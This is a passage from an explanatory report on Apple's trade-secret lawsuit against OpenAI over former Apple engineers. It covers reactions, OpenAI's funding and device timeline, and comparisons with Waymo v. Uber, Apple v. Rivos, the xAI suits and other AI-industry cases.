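Other people were amazed that Apple's employees had apparently discussed all this on Apple's own machines. A participant in the Scanalyst forum thread *Apple v. OpenAI* counted at least 12 mentions of Apple-issued devices in the complaint. The employees may have been less reckless than this suggests if iMessage copied the messages to the laptops automatically.

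OpenAI complains that Apple monitors its former employees too closely, while some people online criticized Apple for being too lax. One Hacker News user asked "why wasn't the device locked and located", and the technology commentator Corey Quinn remarked that Apple apparently hadn't revoked Liu's access.

Another Hacker News user thought "an Apple manager wants to send a signal to everyone leaving". Apple did have reason to worry about departures. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI attracted Apple's staff with new kinds of devices and better pay. Gurman says Apple lost so many iPhone product designers that it had to rebuild parts of the team, according to Hartley Charlton of MacRumors, quoted by Tsai (2026). Apple also offered bigger retention bonuses, and executives personally tried to keep engineers. This shows that Apple wanted people to stay, but not that it sued for that reason. It's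 also hard to tell whether the lawsuit has slowed departures, because the companies' counts of about 400 are too rough to show a change.

Tsai, a Mac software developer who blogs about Apple, found the allegations "detailed and shocking". Given how heavily OpenAI recruited from Apple, he thought it hard to believe that Sam Altman and Jony Ive, whom Apple hasn't sued, didn't know about the alleged conduct. He thought it just as hard to believe that they knew and expected to get away with it.

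M.G. Siegler, a technology writer whom Tsai also quotes, was more cautious about how far the wrongdoing went. He thought Apple had a case against only "two and maybe three individuals", but expected it to have one against many more by the time of a trial. Apple has since accused at least 11 others of keeping or using its information, though it hasn't sued them.

Some of the people Tsai quotes had little sympathy for either company. Jeff Johnson, a developer, joked that he thought OpenAI had finished stealing after it took "literally everything on the internet", a reference to the material AI companies train their models on. Another developer, Steve Troughton-Smith, wrote a mock complaint about a company that hired a partner's employees and took its secrets. Tsai explains that he meant Apple, which the medical-device maker Masimo has accused of doing this. One of Tsai's readers called the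 alleged theft "an absolutely victimless crime" and pretended to be horrified that OpenAI might know how to finish metal.

### Rivals and investors

Elon Musk told Altman on X, "you then stole all of Apple's phone technology!" Apple's allegations are narrower. Musk's company xAI competes with OpenAI, and he had recently lost his own trial against OpenAI. The day after Apple sued, Altman wrote on X that he was "not afraid of apple" but had "tremendous respect" for it. He called it an "s-tier company", gaming slang for the top rank.

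OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so the lawsuit couldn't move a public share price. The closest substitute is what private investors have been willing to pay, which was changing for other reasons:

- **June 2026:** OpenAI was already leaning towards delaying its share offering until 2027. Quartz (2026), citing *The New York Times*, says its advisers gave Altman a choice between waiting for a $1 trillion valuation and accepting a lower one to list sooner. He refused to go below $1 trillion.
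- **Mid-September:** OpenAI was discussing a private funding round instead. Investors had offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion, but OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion (Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*).
- **Late September:** OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at about $1.4 trillion, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Seeks $30 Billion Funding At $1.4 Trillion Valuation*. That valuation was therefore the target for the private round, not for the share offering.
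- **End of October:** OpenAI cut its target to about $20 billion after some investors reduced their commitments during a sell-off in AI stocks (Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). The new valuation was $1.25 trillion, and OpenAI had reportedly secured about $11 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026).
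- **Early December:** The round was still open, and OpenAI expected to go public in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026)).

EconoTimes blames weak investor interest for the lower targets and doesn't mention Apple. HedgeCo.Net points to doubts about whether spending on data centers and chips will pay off. *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's backers are worried about its valuation. The lawsuit may have added to these doubts, but it can't explain why OpenAI was considering a delay in June.

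The lawsuit could still complicate OpenAI's share offering. A company going public in the United States must disclose important lawsuits to investors. If OpenAI keeps to its new timetable, it will list before the trial starts on 19 July 2027, and investors will have to value its shares without knowing whether it will have to redesign its devices. Lowenstein Sandler advises investors to consider how much of the value they expect depends on when those devices arrive.

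For now that share may be small. OpenAI paid about $6.5 billion for io, roughly 0.5% of the $1.25 trillion valuation. Damages of a few hundred million dollars, as in some earlier trade-secret cases, would hardly matter to a company worth that much. A court order that kept OpenAI's first hardware product off the market could matter more, because investors may be counting on hardware as a new source of growth.

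### Has the lawsuit delayed the device?

Fortune's *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware* (2026) calls Apple's action a "scorched-earth lawsuit", filed before OpenAI had released a device. Dyck made the most drastic prediction, that OpenAI's hardware development "will likely be completely derailed". She thought the company would do best to start again or change direction. Big Technology's *Apple’s lawsuit against OpenAI makes serious claims. Will they matter?* suggests instead that OpenAI has probably already applied whatever it learned, so a court may be too late to make much difference unless a judge clearly orders the company to stop.

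OpenAI's first device was already delayed when Apple sued. OpenAI had originally hoped to ship it by the end of 2026, but in February, five months before the lawsuit, it said in the iyO trademark case that the device wouldn't ship before the end of February 2027 and that it hadn't yet made any packaging or marketing materials (MacRumors' *OpenAI's Jony Ive-Designed Device Delayed to 2027* (2026)).

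Soon after Apple sued, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI still planned to unveil the device in 2026 and release it in 2027, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI hardware timeline reportedly unchanged after Apple trade secret theft lawsuit* (2026). But Gurman argued in July that the lawsuit was already hurting OpenAI's hardware plans, and TNW later wrote that it had delayed them. These reports could all be right if the work fell behind but the schedule had enough spare time to keep the planned launch dates.

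The agreement Davila approved in October doesn't pause work on any product, which so far fits Big Technology's prediction better than Dyck's. OpenAI could put its speaker on sale before the trial, but if Apple then won a permanent injunction, OpenAI might have to change a product already in production.

### Suppliers and the ChatGPT deal

Sierra IP Law's *Apple OpenAI Trade Secret Lawsuit* predicted that an injunction could restrict OpenAI's dealings with suppliers. The October agreement doesn't name any supplier. OpenAI instead accuses Apple of "unlawfully pressuring vendors not to work with OpenAI" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *OpenAI Countersues Apple*). Apple denies trying to suppress competition.

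Suppliers might have become more careful even without a threat, because Apple has publicly accused OpenAI of tricking one of them into using a secret process. A finishing shop that gets an order from OpenAI now has good reason to ask who owns the technique, and a shop that relies on Apple might turn the order down. That could delay OpenAI even if it wins the case.

The lawsuit immediately raised doubts about Apple and OpenAI's ChatGPT partnership. John Gruber thought continuing it was "untenable" in practice (Daring Fireball's *Apple Sues OpenAI, io, and Former Employees, Alleging Theft of Trade Secrets* (2026)), even though Apple had written that it was keeping the agreement out of the case. The writer Nick Heer, quoted in Tsai's July post, noticed that Apple had repeatedly mentioned OpenAI on an earlier version of its Apple Intelligence web page but no longer did so. Apple may have removed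 the references because of the dispute or because it had turned to Google for its AI features in January, and their removal doesn't mean the agreement has ended.

Before the lawsuit, OpenAI had reportedly considered accusing Apple of breaching the ChatGPT agreement, but the reported complaints in its countersuit don't concern ChatGPT. Both companies therefore seem to have kept the agreement out of court so far, which would make it easier to continue it or end it quietly.

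## How did earlier lawsuits over departing engineers end?

The two closest precedents both ended in settlements. In 2018 Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google, settled with Uber on the fifth day of trial for a stake in Uber worth about $245 million. In 2024 Apple settled with Rivos, a chip startup that had hired nearly fifty Apple employees, in return for a forensic search of the startup's systems. Judge Davila, who is also hearing the OpenAI case, had dismissed Apple's trade-secret claim against Rivos but let claims against several engineers go ahead. Apple's complaint against OpenAI contains much of what he found missing from the claim against Rivos.

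### Waymo v. Uber

Anthony Levandowski was a star engineer on Google's self-driving project, where he worked on lidar, a sensor that maps a car's surroundings with lasers. In December 2015 he downloaded more than 14,000 confidential files to his work laptop, connected a portable storage device for about eight hours, and then wiped the laptop. In January 2016 he told a colleague that he planned to "replicate" the company's lidar, and resigned without notice. Uber bought his new startup, Otto, that August for about $680 million and put him in charge of its self-driving cars. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in his 2017 injunction order in *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al*.

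Waymo discovered the downloads in October 2016 but didn't sue until February 2017. In between, a circuit-board supplier accidentally copied a Waymo employee into an email with drawings of an Uber board that Waymo thought closely resembled its own. Uber argued that the delay showed Waymo was in no hurry. Alsup replied that Uber couldn't criticize Waymo both for lacking evidence of use and for waiting until it had some. That reasoning would only partly answer OpenAI's complaint about Apple's five months of silence, because Apple found Liu's circuit simulation after suing.

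Waymo sued Uber and Otto but not Levandowski, whose employment agreements sent disputes to arbitration. Uber tried to use those agreements to move the whole case out of court. Judge Alsup refused, which kept the case in public view, Fortune (2017) reports. He also referred the matter to federal prosecutors. Orrick's *ROADBLOCK IN PLACE* (2017) reports that Levandowski was by then refusing to answer most questions, citing his Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, and that he lost an appeal over what Uber could reveal about him.

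In May 2017 Alsup granted a limited injunction. He thought Uber knew or should have known about the files when it hired Levandowski, and that some of Waymo's information had probably reached Uber's lidar designs. But he dismissed the first of Waymo's 121 claimed trade secrets as "Optics 101". Waymo's expert had also wrongly predicted from the supplier's drawings that Uber's lidar copied a patented lens design.

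Alsup therefore let Uber continue its lidar work and even keep using the features that looked copied. He ordered it to:

- take Levandowski off lidar
- get the files back
- account under oath for everyone who had seen or heard any part of them
- let Waymo's lawyers and an expert inspect its lidar work

He said Waymo's overreaching was one reason he didn't grant it a broader order. Apple, whose list has grown to at least 481 secrets, runs the same risk if it asks Davila for one.

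Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, a Stanford law professor, was surprised that Waymo got an injunction at all, according to Stanford Law School. The injunction meant Uber had to get files from Levandowski, who wouldn't discuss them. Uber fired him at the end of May after he failed to cooperate. An appeals court later let Waymo see a report by investigators Uber had hired before it bought Otto. Levandowski had told the investigators that he had found and destroyed five disks of Google data.

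Waymo's trade-secret case against Uber went to trial on 5 February 2018, less than a year after Waymo sued. By then, Waymo had cut its list of alleged trade secrets to eight. Travis Kalanick, Uber's former chief executive, testified, and Uber's lawyers told the jury that none of Waymo's secrets had ended up in Uber's cars. The companies settled on 9 February, before the jury reached a verdict.

Waymo received 0.34% of Uber's shares, worth about $245 million at a valuation of $72 billion. It had estimated its damages at about $1.9 billion. Uber also promised not to use Waymo's confidential information in its vehicles. Its new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, expressed regret but said he didn't believe any trade secrets had reached Uber.

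Levandowski ended up much worse off than Uber. Arbitrators ruled against him in a separate case over his recruiting of Google staff, and he filed for bankruptcy in March 2020 after a court ordered him to pay Google $179 million. Prosecutors had charged him with 33 counts of stealing or trying to steal trade secrets. He pleaded guilty to one, admitting that after he resigned he had opened a document tracking the project's progress. Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he served any of it. Prosecutors never charged Uber in the case.

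### Apple v. Rivos

Rivos began in 2021 as a secretive startup designing systems-on-a-chip, which put a computer's main components on a single chip. Apple sued Rivos in April 2022, alleging a "coordinated campaign" to recruit people with access to Apple's chip secrets, 9to5Mac reports. Rivos responded that it was making data-center chips with an open-source architecture and competed with Apple only for employees, according to Law Street Media's *Apple Rival Rivos Seeks Early End of Trade Secret Misappropriation Case*.

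The case started much like the one against OpenAI. Apple relied on the same forensic expert, Daniel Roffman, and asked for an emergency order against one engineer, Ricky Wen. The two sides resolved that request by agreement within a month, and another judge gave Apple part of the early discovery it wanted.

Davila ruled on the motions to dismiss in August 2023. His order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Apple Inc. v. Rivos, Inc. et al* (2023), sorts the engineers by what they did shortly before leaving:

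| Defendant | What Apple alleged | Trade-secret claim | Contract claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen | Moved 390 gigabytes to a personal drive, about half of it personal photos and videos, and nearly 400 project files to Google Drive | Survived | Survived |
| Jim Hardage | Moved 37 gigabytes to external drives in his last days | Survived | Survived |
| Prabhu Rajamani | Transferred chip designs until his last day | Survived | Survived |
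| Laurent Pinot | Kept weekly backups that he had started before Rivos approached him | Dismissed | Survived |
| Weidong Ye | Still had source code in iCloud | Dismissed | Dismissed |
| Kai Wang | Still had synced work folders in iCloud | Not sued on this claim | Survived |
| Rivos | Acquired secrets through its new employees | Dismissed | Not sued on this claim |

Davila could infer that the first three engineers had used the files or might use them, because they took so much just before starting similar jobs. It didn't matter at that stage that Rivos used a different chip architecture. OpenAI would therefore have trouble getting a claim dismissed by arguing only that it is making a speaker and not a phone. But keeping files wasn't misappropriation by itself, which could help many former Apple employees at OpenAI who have only leftover files in iCloud.

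Davila rejected Apple's argument against Rivos. The engineers didn't work for Rivos when they took the files, so he wouldn't treat the taking as the company's act. Rivos had advised recruits on how to leave Apple, but Davila held that this wasn't a way of acquiring secrets. By Apple's own account, Rivos's chief executive had told recruits not to keep Apple's information. Apple also argued that Rivos had approved the thefts afterwards, but Davila held that an employer can become responsible this way only for wrongs people commit while they work for it, and Apple hadn't alleged any.

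To sue the new employer successfully, then, Apple had to allege one of two things. Either the company itself got people to break their promises or otherwise acquired secrets improperly, or its employees took, used or disclosed secrets while working there, in a way that made the company responsible. (The company's own use of a secret would also count, but Apple had stopped arguing that Rivos used any.)

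Other parts of the ruling favored Apple. Davila accepted that Apple had identified its secrets well enough, largely because it had attached sealed declarations describing particular chip files. He also said courts generally presume harm once a plaintiff shows misappropriation. OpenAI would have had to overcome both points for its August arguments about vague secrets and "boilerplate" harm to succeed.

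Davila gave Apple 21 days to amend its complaint. Apple said Pinot had admitted under oath that he deliberately kept documents for reference and looked at them at Rivos, but Davila wouldn't consider this because it wasn't in the complaint. In the OpenAI case, Apple's proposed amendment about Tan's MacBook would avoid the same problem.

Rivos countersued in September 2023. Like OpenAI three years later, it complained that Apple let staff keep work documents in iCloud and didn't inspect their data when they left. Fortune (2023) reports that Rivos accused Apple of reusing a "playbook" from its 2019 suit against Gerard Williams, a chip designer who had co-founded the startup Nuvia. Apple had asked to dismiss that suit in April 2023, after the chipmaker Qualcomm bought Nuvia for $1.4 billion.

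Apple and six former employees dropped their claims against each other in January 2024, according to Slashdot's *Apple Is Settling Chip Secrets Theft Case Against Startup Rivos, Former Employees*. In February, Apple and the startup Rivos announced an agreement to settle. The agreement provided for "remediation of Apple confidential information" based on a forensic examination of Rivos's systems, according to the joint filing quoted in Claims Journal's *Apple is Settling Chip Secrets Theft Case Against Startup Rivos* (2024). Remediation usually means finding the files and removing them. The companies didn't announce a payment.

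### Suing only the engineer

Apple doesn't always sue the new employer. In a complaint filed in state court on 24 June, Apple (2025) accused Di Liu, an engineer on its Vision Pro headset, of breaking his Intellectual Property Agreement. (He is not the Liu in the OpenAI case.) Apple alleges that he said he was leaving for his family and his health when he already had an offer from Snap, which makes augmented-reality glasses, and that he copied thousands of files to a cloud folder named "Personal" three days before he left.

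Apple sued the engineer for breach of contract. It didn't sue Snap or make a trade-secret claim. It asked for damages, the return of its files, and an inspection of his devices and accounts by an expert of its choice. A contract claim can survive where a trade-secret claim fails, as in Pinot's case, but Apple couldn't use this one to get an order against Snap.

The complaint also helps explain why Apple objects so strongly to OpenAI telling recruits to hide their new employer. Apple says it would have cut off Di Liu's access immediately if he had told the truth about where he was going, and he allegedly copied the files during his two weeks' notice.

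### What does this suggest about a settlement?

Only about 1% of federal civil cases reach trial, and some of those, like Waymo's, settle during the trial. Motorola did win a verdict against the Chinese radio maker Hytera, which it sued in 2017 after engineers left with thousands of Motorola's files. In 2020 a jury awarded Motorola $764.6 million, which the judge later cut to about $544 million. Hytera had copied Motorola's source code into its own radios, which is much stronger evidence of use than Waymo or Apple had when they settled.

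Early orders seem to affect settlement talks even when they don't restrict the product. Waymo used its injunction to get files, sworn answers and access to Uber's engineers, so it entered settlement talks knowing far more than when it sued. In the Rivos case, an early agreement and limited discovery served part of the same purpose. Apple already has a similar agreement from OpenAI, as well as copies of the data on employees' devices. Apple also got a search of Rivos's own systems. It doesn't yet have one of OpenAI's systems and would probably ask for it in a settlement.

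A settlement could also include shares. Uber, which was private in 2018 as OpenAI is now, settled without spending cash by giving up a small stake. The same 0.34% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $4.25 billion at its latest valuation of $1.25 trillion. This figure is only an illustration, because the settlement amount would depend on what Apple could prove, not on OpenAI's valuation.

OpenAI expects to go public before the July trial, and it has a good reason to settle before it does. Apple has less reason to hurry, unless OpenAI's countersuit reveals something embarrassing to Apple. Rivos settled within five months of countersuing, though the timing alone doesn't show that its counterclaims persuaded Apple to settle.

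Neither settlement stopped the competing product. Patricia Dyck cited Uber as a model when she advised OpenAI to change direction, according to Biermann. But Uber kept developing self-driving cars for almost three years after its settlement. By the time it sold the unit in 2020, it had other reasons to give up, including a March 2018 crash in which one of its test cars killed a pedestrian.

### How does the case against OpenAI compare?

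Chang Liu allegedly downloaded 37 documents, far fewer than Levandowski's 14,000. But he allegedly did so while already working for OpenAI, whereas Levandowski and the Rivos engineers took files before leaving their employers. Liu's timing supplies one of the things Davila found missing in 2023. Tan's alleged copying of his whole MacBook looks more like Wen's case because it happened in his last two weeks at Apple. Davila could treat it as evidence against Tan without holding OpenAI responsible for it.

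As evidence of use, Waymo could point to matching details in the two companies' lidar, but searches hadn't found any of its files on Uber's servers. Apple, by contrast, says it can trace a schematic into a simulation and cost figures into slides, but it hasn't publicly matched any part of an OpenAI device to one of its secrets. It may not be able to until it sees the research files that Judge Davila has so far refused to give it. In the Rivos case, Apple had stopped arguing that Rivos had used its secrets by the time Davila ruled.

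Apple's case looks most like Waymo's in the seniority of the executives involved. Levandowski ran Uber's self-driving program and reported to Kalanick, and Tan runs OpenAI's hardware division. Judge Alsup noted that Uber had made a less senior recruit promise in writing not to bring anyone else's secrets, but that it offered no evidence of a similar letter to Levandowski. Such a letter to Tan would help OpenAI, though less if he used Apple's files anyway. Apple also accuses Tan of asking candidates for parts and secret plans, whereas Rivos's chief executive had told recruits to leave Apple's information behind.

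The dates could still help OpenAI, because Apple says Tan began consulting the files in 2024, before OpenAI bought io. Waymo had a similar problem with Otto, but it had evidence that Uber was planning the purchase with Levandowski before he resigned. Apple will need to show either that OpenAI was behind io from the start, as Apple claims, or that Tan kept using the files after the acquisition.

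## How does the case compare with other trade-secret fights among AI companies?

The closest comparison is a September 2025 lawsuit in which xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused OpenAI of hiring its staff to get source code and data-center know-how. Judge Rita Lin dismissed it twice, the second time for good, because xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI itself did anything wrong. xAI has appealed. Apple's evidence looks stronger, mainly because Apple says Liu and Tan used its files while developing the defendants' devices. In most other recent cases, AI companies have sued the departing employee, not the new employer.

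### xAI v. Li

Xuechen Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. xAI says he had access to all its technology (PPC Land, *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*). In July 2025 he sold about $7 million of his shares back to the company in two transactions. xAI alleges he copied its files on 25 July, the day he completed the second (Keegan, *Musk's xAI sues former employee, alleging theft of trade secrets*). He resigned three days later to join OpenAI.

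xAI sued him on 28 August. The day before, FBI agents had searched his home, car and hotel room and seized phones, computers and a flash drive, according to Li's own filings, which Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes. Li denies wrongdoing.

On 2 September Judge Lin issued a temporary restraining order requiring Li to hand over his devices and accounts for up to 14 days so that experts could find and remove xAI's information. Until xAI confirmed that it was gone, he couldn't work on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or discuss the subject with their employees (US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025)). This is much stricter than the October agreement in Apple's case, which leaves Liu and Tan in their jobs.

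Li's lawyer had conceded that Judge Lin would issue some kind of order, but worried that obeying it could help prosecutors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). A week later Lin ruled that Li had to answer questions under oath but could invoke his Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination one question at a time. A civil jury may hold that silence against him. Chang Liu, by contrast, has given the court a written account.

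The case against Li was still pending in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

### xAI v. OpenAI

xAI said it discovered a wider campaign while investigating Li. In its complaint of 24 September 2025, it accused OpenAI of targeting people who knew its source code and its "operational advantages in launching data centers", and of inducing them to break their confidentiality agreements (Brittain, in *Musk's xAI Accuses Rival OpenAI of Stealing Trade Secrets*). Besides Li, it focused on Jimmy Fraiture, another engineer, and a senior finance executive it didn't name.

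On 24 July, the day before Li allegedly copied the code, an OpenAI recruiter sent him a link. xAI was suspicious of the link, which it believed led to a cloud storage folder. In its answer, OpenAI (2025) reproduced the recruiter's emails and said the link opened a folder of documents about pay and benefits, to which Li couldn't upload anything. If so, the link isn't evidence of theft. OpenAI also said it had no contact with the finance executive until several weeks after he left xAI.

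Parts of OpenAI's defense against xAI resemble what it now says about Apple. OpenAI complained that xAI had staff use personal messaging apps for work and kept sending company information to some of them after they left. It also called the lawsuit an attempt to "bully and threaten" people who changed jobs. OpenAI said it had repeatedly asked xAI's lawyers for details before the suit so it could investigate, but the emails it published about Apple's February letter contain no such request.

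xAI replaced its complaint in October with a more detailed one. It now listed Grok's training methods, for example, and the way xAI arranges cables, power and cooling in its data centers. Lin said in January 2026 that she was inclined to hold back discovery until she had decided whether to dismiss the case. She also planned to set a deadline after which xAI couldn't claim any more secrets, as Daily Journal's *Federal judge weighs staying discovery in xAI suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. OpenAI could ask Davila for a similar deadline, since Apple's list has more than quadrupled.

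At a hearing on 3 February, xAI argued that the "whole gestalt" of its allegations against individual employees was enough to support a case against OpenAI (Atkins (2026), in *XAI Fights Uphill To Keep Alive OpenAI IP Theft Suit*). Lin disagreed. In her ruling of 24 February she considered what xAI said about each person, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026):

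- **Li** allegedly uploaded all of xAI's source code to a personal account, but he never started work at OpenAI.
- **Fraiture** allegedly copied files, including a recording of a meeting where Musk discussed the company's plans. xAI didn't allege that he used them at OpenAI.
- **Two others** kept work chats on their own devices and later shared them with someone xAI couldn't identify.
- **One person** tried to open an internal xAI document about data centers after starting at OpenAI, but failed.
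- **Two more** moved to OpenAI without, as far as xAI alleged, taking anything.

Lin wrote, "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself." Several people had taken information at around the same time, and two of them had exchanged encrypted messages with the same recruiter, but she didn't think this showed that OpenAI had encouraged them. She also said that if a company were liable for what a new hire took before joining, even if the company never used it, hiring anyone with a competitor's files would be a legal risk. Davila had reached much the same conclusion in the Rivos case.

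xAI's early success against Li hurt its case against OpenAI. The lawyer Sarah Tishler (2026), in *XAI V. OpenAI*, points out that OpenAI withdrew Li's job offer after the restraining order, so xAI could no longer argue that OpenAI had used his files.

Lin gave xAI until 17 March to file a new complaint. xAI asked for six months to investigate, but she refused and said it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). The new complaint focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI claimed that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning, a way of training a model by rewarding good answers, and so wanted to learn how xAI had built Grok 4, a model released that July.

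On 15 June 2026 Lin dismissed this version too, Claims Journal reports. She considered asking candidates about earlier work routine, and said xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have revealed anything confidential. She didn't let xAI try again, which she thought would be "futile".

xAI filed its opening brief in the Ninth Circuit on 24 August. It argues that Lin set "an impossibly high bar" and gave dishonest companies "a roadmap" for avoiding liability (MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026)). The appeal seems to be still pending. A decision would bind Davila, and it could come before Apple's trial in July. If the Ninth Circuit reverses Lin, OpenAI will find it harder to get Apple's amended complaint dismissed. If it agrees with her about interviews, Apple's claims about job candidates will look weaker, but its claims about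 Liu's simulation and Tan's slides won't change much.

### What does Apple have that xAI didn't?

Apple sued less than four weeks after Lin's second ruling, so its lawyers could see what had gone wrong for xAI. Tishler had suggested in March what xAI needed to add:

| What could connect OpenAI to the theft | What Apple alleges |
|---|---|
| Recruiters told candidates to bring confidential material | OpenAI asked in writing for prototypes and design files, though the quoted instructions don't mention Apple or secrets |
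| A job depended on handing over secrets | OpenAI required slides about past work, but Apple quotes no demand for secrets in return for a job |
| OpenAI's products or internal systems reflect the stolen information | Liu simulated an Apple circuit, and Tan put Apple's costs into slides about the defendants' devices |

Apple's evidence is strongest on the last point. Liu allegedly opened Apple's files five times while at OpenAI, whereas the only person xAI accused of trying to open its files from inside OpenAI didn't succeed. xAI also never alleged anything as specific as the circuit simulation.

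The interview claims are more alike. Li's presentation resembles the "Technical Deep Dive" OpenAI asked of Apple's engineers, and under Lin's reasoning, that request alone wouldn't be enough. But Lin also relied on what the interviewers knew. An OpenAI researcher who had never worked at xAI might not recognize one of its secrets in a presentation, whereas Tan had worked at Apple. If he asked about an unannounced product by its codename, he could hardly have thought the answer was public.

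Apple has also had much more access to OpenAI's evidence than xAI did. xAI lost before it could make full use of discovery against OpenAI, while Davila gave Apple early access to copies of devices and interview records. Apple made some of its most serious claims about Tan only after that. It is unclear whether xAI would have found anything similar with the same access.

Apple and xAI have both accused OpenAI of using recruitment to get trade secrets, but the fact that there are two accusations doesn't make either one true. Federal evidence rules generally don't let a plaintiff argue that a defendant probably did something because it had done it before, and xAI hasn't shown that OpenAI did what it alleges.

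The xAI case may still matter for what OpenAI knew. When Liu joined in January 2026, OpenAI had been defending itself against xAI for four months, so it had good reason to check what new engineers brought with them. OpenAI told the court in that case that it requires all new employees to agree not to bring or use a former employer's confidential information. Liu and Tan presumably signed such an agreement, but a candidate at an interview wouldn't have.

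### Scale AI, Palantir and X

Scale AI, which prepares training data for other companies' models, sued its competitor Mercor on 3 September 2025, days after xAI sued Li. It also sued Eugene Ling, a former manager who had joined Mercor. Scale alleges that Ling downloaded more than 100 documents, many about Scale's customer strategy, to a personal Google Drive while he was in contact with Mercor. It also says he met Mercor's chief executive while still at Scale (Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025)).

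Scale says Ling shared the documents with Mercor (Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor*, 2025). Mercor says it never opened his Drive and that, six days before it responded publicly, it offered to have him destroy the files (TechCrunch's *Scale AI is suing a former employee and rival Mercor*). Destroying them could have also destroyed evidence of whether anyone at Mercor had opened them. Both reports appeared early in the case.

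In New York, Palantir, a data analytics company, sued three former employees who had gone to Percepta, an AI startup owned by the investment firm General Catalyst, but did not sue Percepta itself. Palantir accused Radha Jain, a Percepta co-founder, of using its secrets to build a "copycat" company, according to Carrier Management (2026). Two of the former employees agreed in November 2025 to return data (Law360's *Palantir Technologies, Inc. v. Jain et al*). Palantir then asked the court to bar Hirsh Jain, Percepta's chief executive, from working there for 12 months. It quoted an email in which he said he was "down to pillage the best devs". The three deny taking staff or secrets and say Palantir is trying to crush their startup (Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Poaching Suit Called 'Scare' Tactic by Ex-Employees* (2026)).

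In February 2026 Judge J. Paul Oetken temporarily barred the defendants from recruiting Palantir's staff or using its confidential information. He found that Hirsh Jain and Radha Jain had probably broken promises not to recruit, and that Joanna Cohen, an engineer, had probably broken her confidentiality agreement (Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Palantir AI Workers Blocked From Poaching, Using Secrets* (2026)). But for now he wouldn't enforce their non-compete agreements, so all three could keep working at Percepta. Both sides claimed victory (Insurance Journal's *Palantir Gets Partial Win in Fight With Ex-Workers at AI Startup* (2026)). Palantir would have had little chance of enforcing a non-compete in California.

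Musk's social network X, which belongs to xAI, sued a former head of infrastructure, Yao Yue, in December 2025. It alleges that she copied 6 million lines of source code to USB drives and used its secrets to start her own company, IOP Systems, after X fired her (Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Sues Former Engineer Alleging Trade Secret Theft* (2025)). X says the code helps it run its platform with few resources. No new employer recruited Yue, so this case is less about a competitor's hiring than the others are.

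The table compares these cases with Apple's. The last column gives the most recent reported outcome.

| Case | Who is the defendant? | What was allegedly taken? | Is the new employer a defendant? | What evidence of use is there? | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI v. Li | Li | Source code for Grok | No | None at OpenAI, where he never started | Restraining order in September 2025; still pending in June 2026 |
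| xAI v. OpenAI | OpenAI | Source code, training methods, data-center plans | Yes | None that Lin found sufficient | Dismissed for good in June 2026; xAI has appealed |
| Scale AI v. Mercor | Mercor and Ling | More than 100 documents, many on customer strategy | Yes | Scale says Ling shared the files; Mercor says it never opened them | Filed in September 2025; no ruling reported |
| Palantir v. Jain | Three former employees | Confidential information on software and customers | No | Palantir calls Percepta's product a copy | Partial injunction in February 2026 |
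| X v. Yue | Yue | 6 million lines of source code | She founded her own company | X says she built the company with its secrets | Filed in December 2025; no ruling reported |
| Apple v. Liu | Liu, Tan, OpenAI and io | Hardware designs, manufacturing methods, costs | Yes | A circuit simulation and slides with Apple's costs | Agreement not to use Apple's information; trial in July 2027 |

Suing the employee is easier than suing the competitor, because the employee signed a contract and usually left a record of downloads. But an order against one engineer doesn't stop the competitor from using what it has already learned, and suing an engineer brings in far less money.

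### Why are there so many of these cases?

AI companies compete for a small group of people, many of whom have worked for several of these companies. OpenAI pointed out that xAI's own founders had come from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. An early employee may also know a great deal. Li allegedly had access to everything xAI had built, which would be unusual for an engineer at a company the size of Apple.

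The companies also rely more on secrecy than on patents for many of their methods. A patent would make a training method public, and the owner would struggle to prove infringement because competitors train their models on private servers. Secrecy works well as long as nobody discloses the method. Beck Reed Riden quotes the law professor Tabrez Ebrahim, who says AI inventions are "even more difficult to reverse engineer" than ordinary software. If a competitor can't learn a method by studying the product, the easiest way to learn it may be to hire someone who knows it.

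Copying is also easy. A company's entire source code can fit on a pocket-sized drive, and an engineer may need to download parts of it for ordinary work. But much valuable knowledge isn't in a file. A researcher who leaves after a year of failed training runs knows what didn't work, which is the same kind of "negative know-how" that Apple claims as a secret.

Someone may also try to get a company's unwritten information by eavesdropping. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports that prosecutors accuse a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives, though it doesn't describe this as a trade-secret charge.

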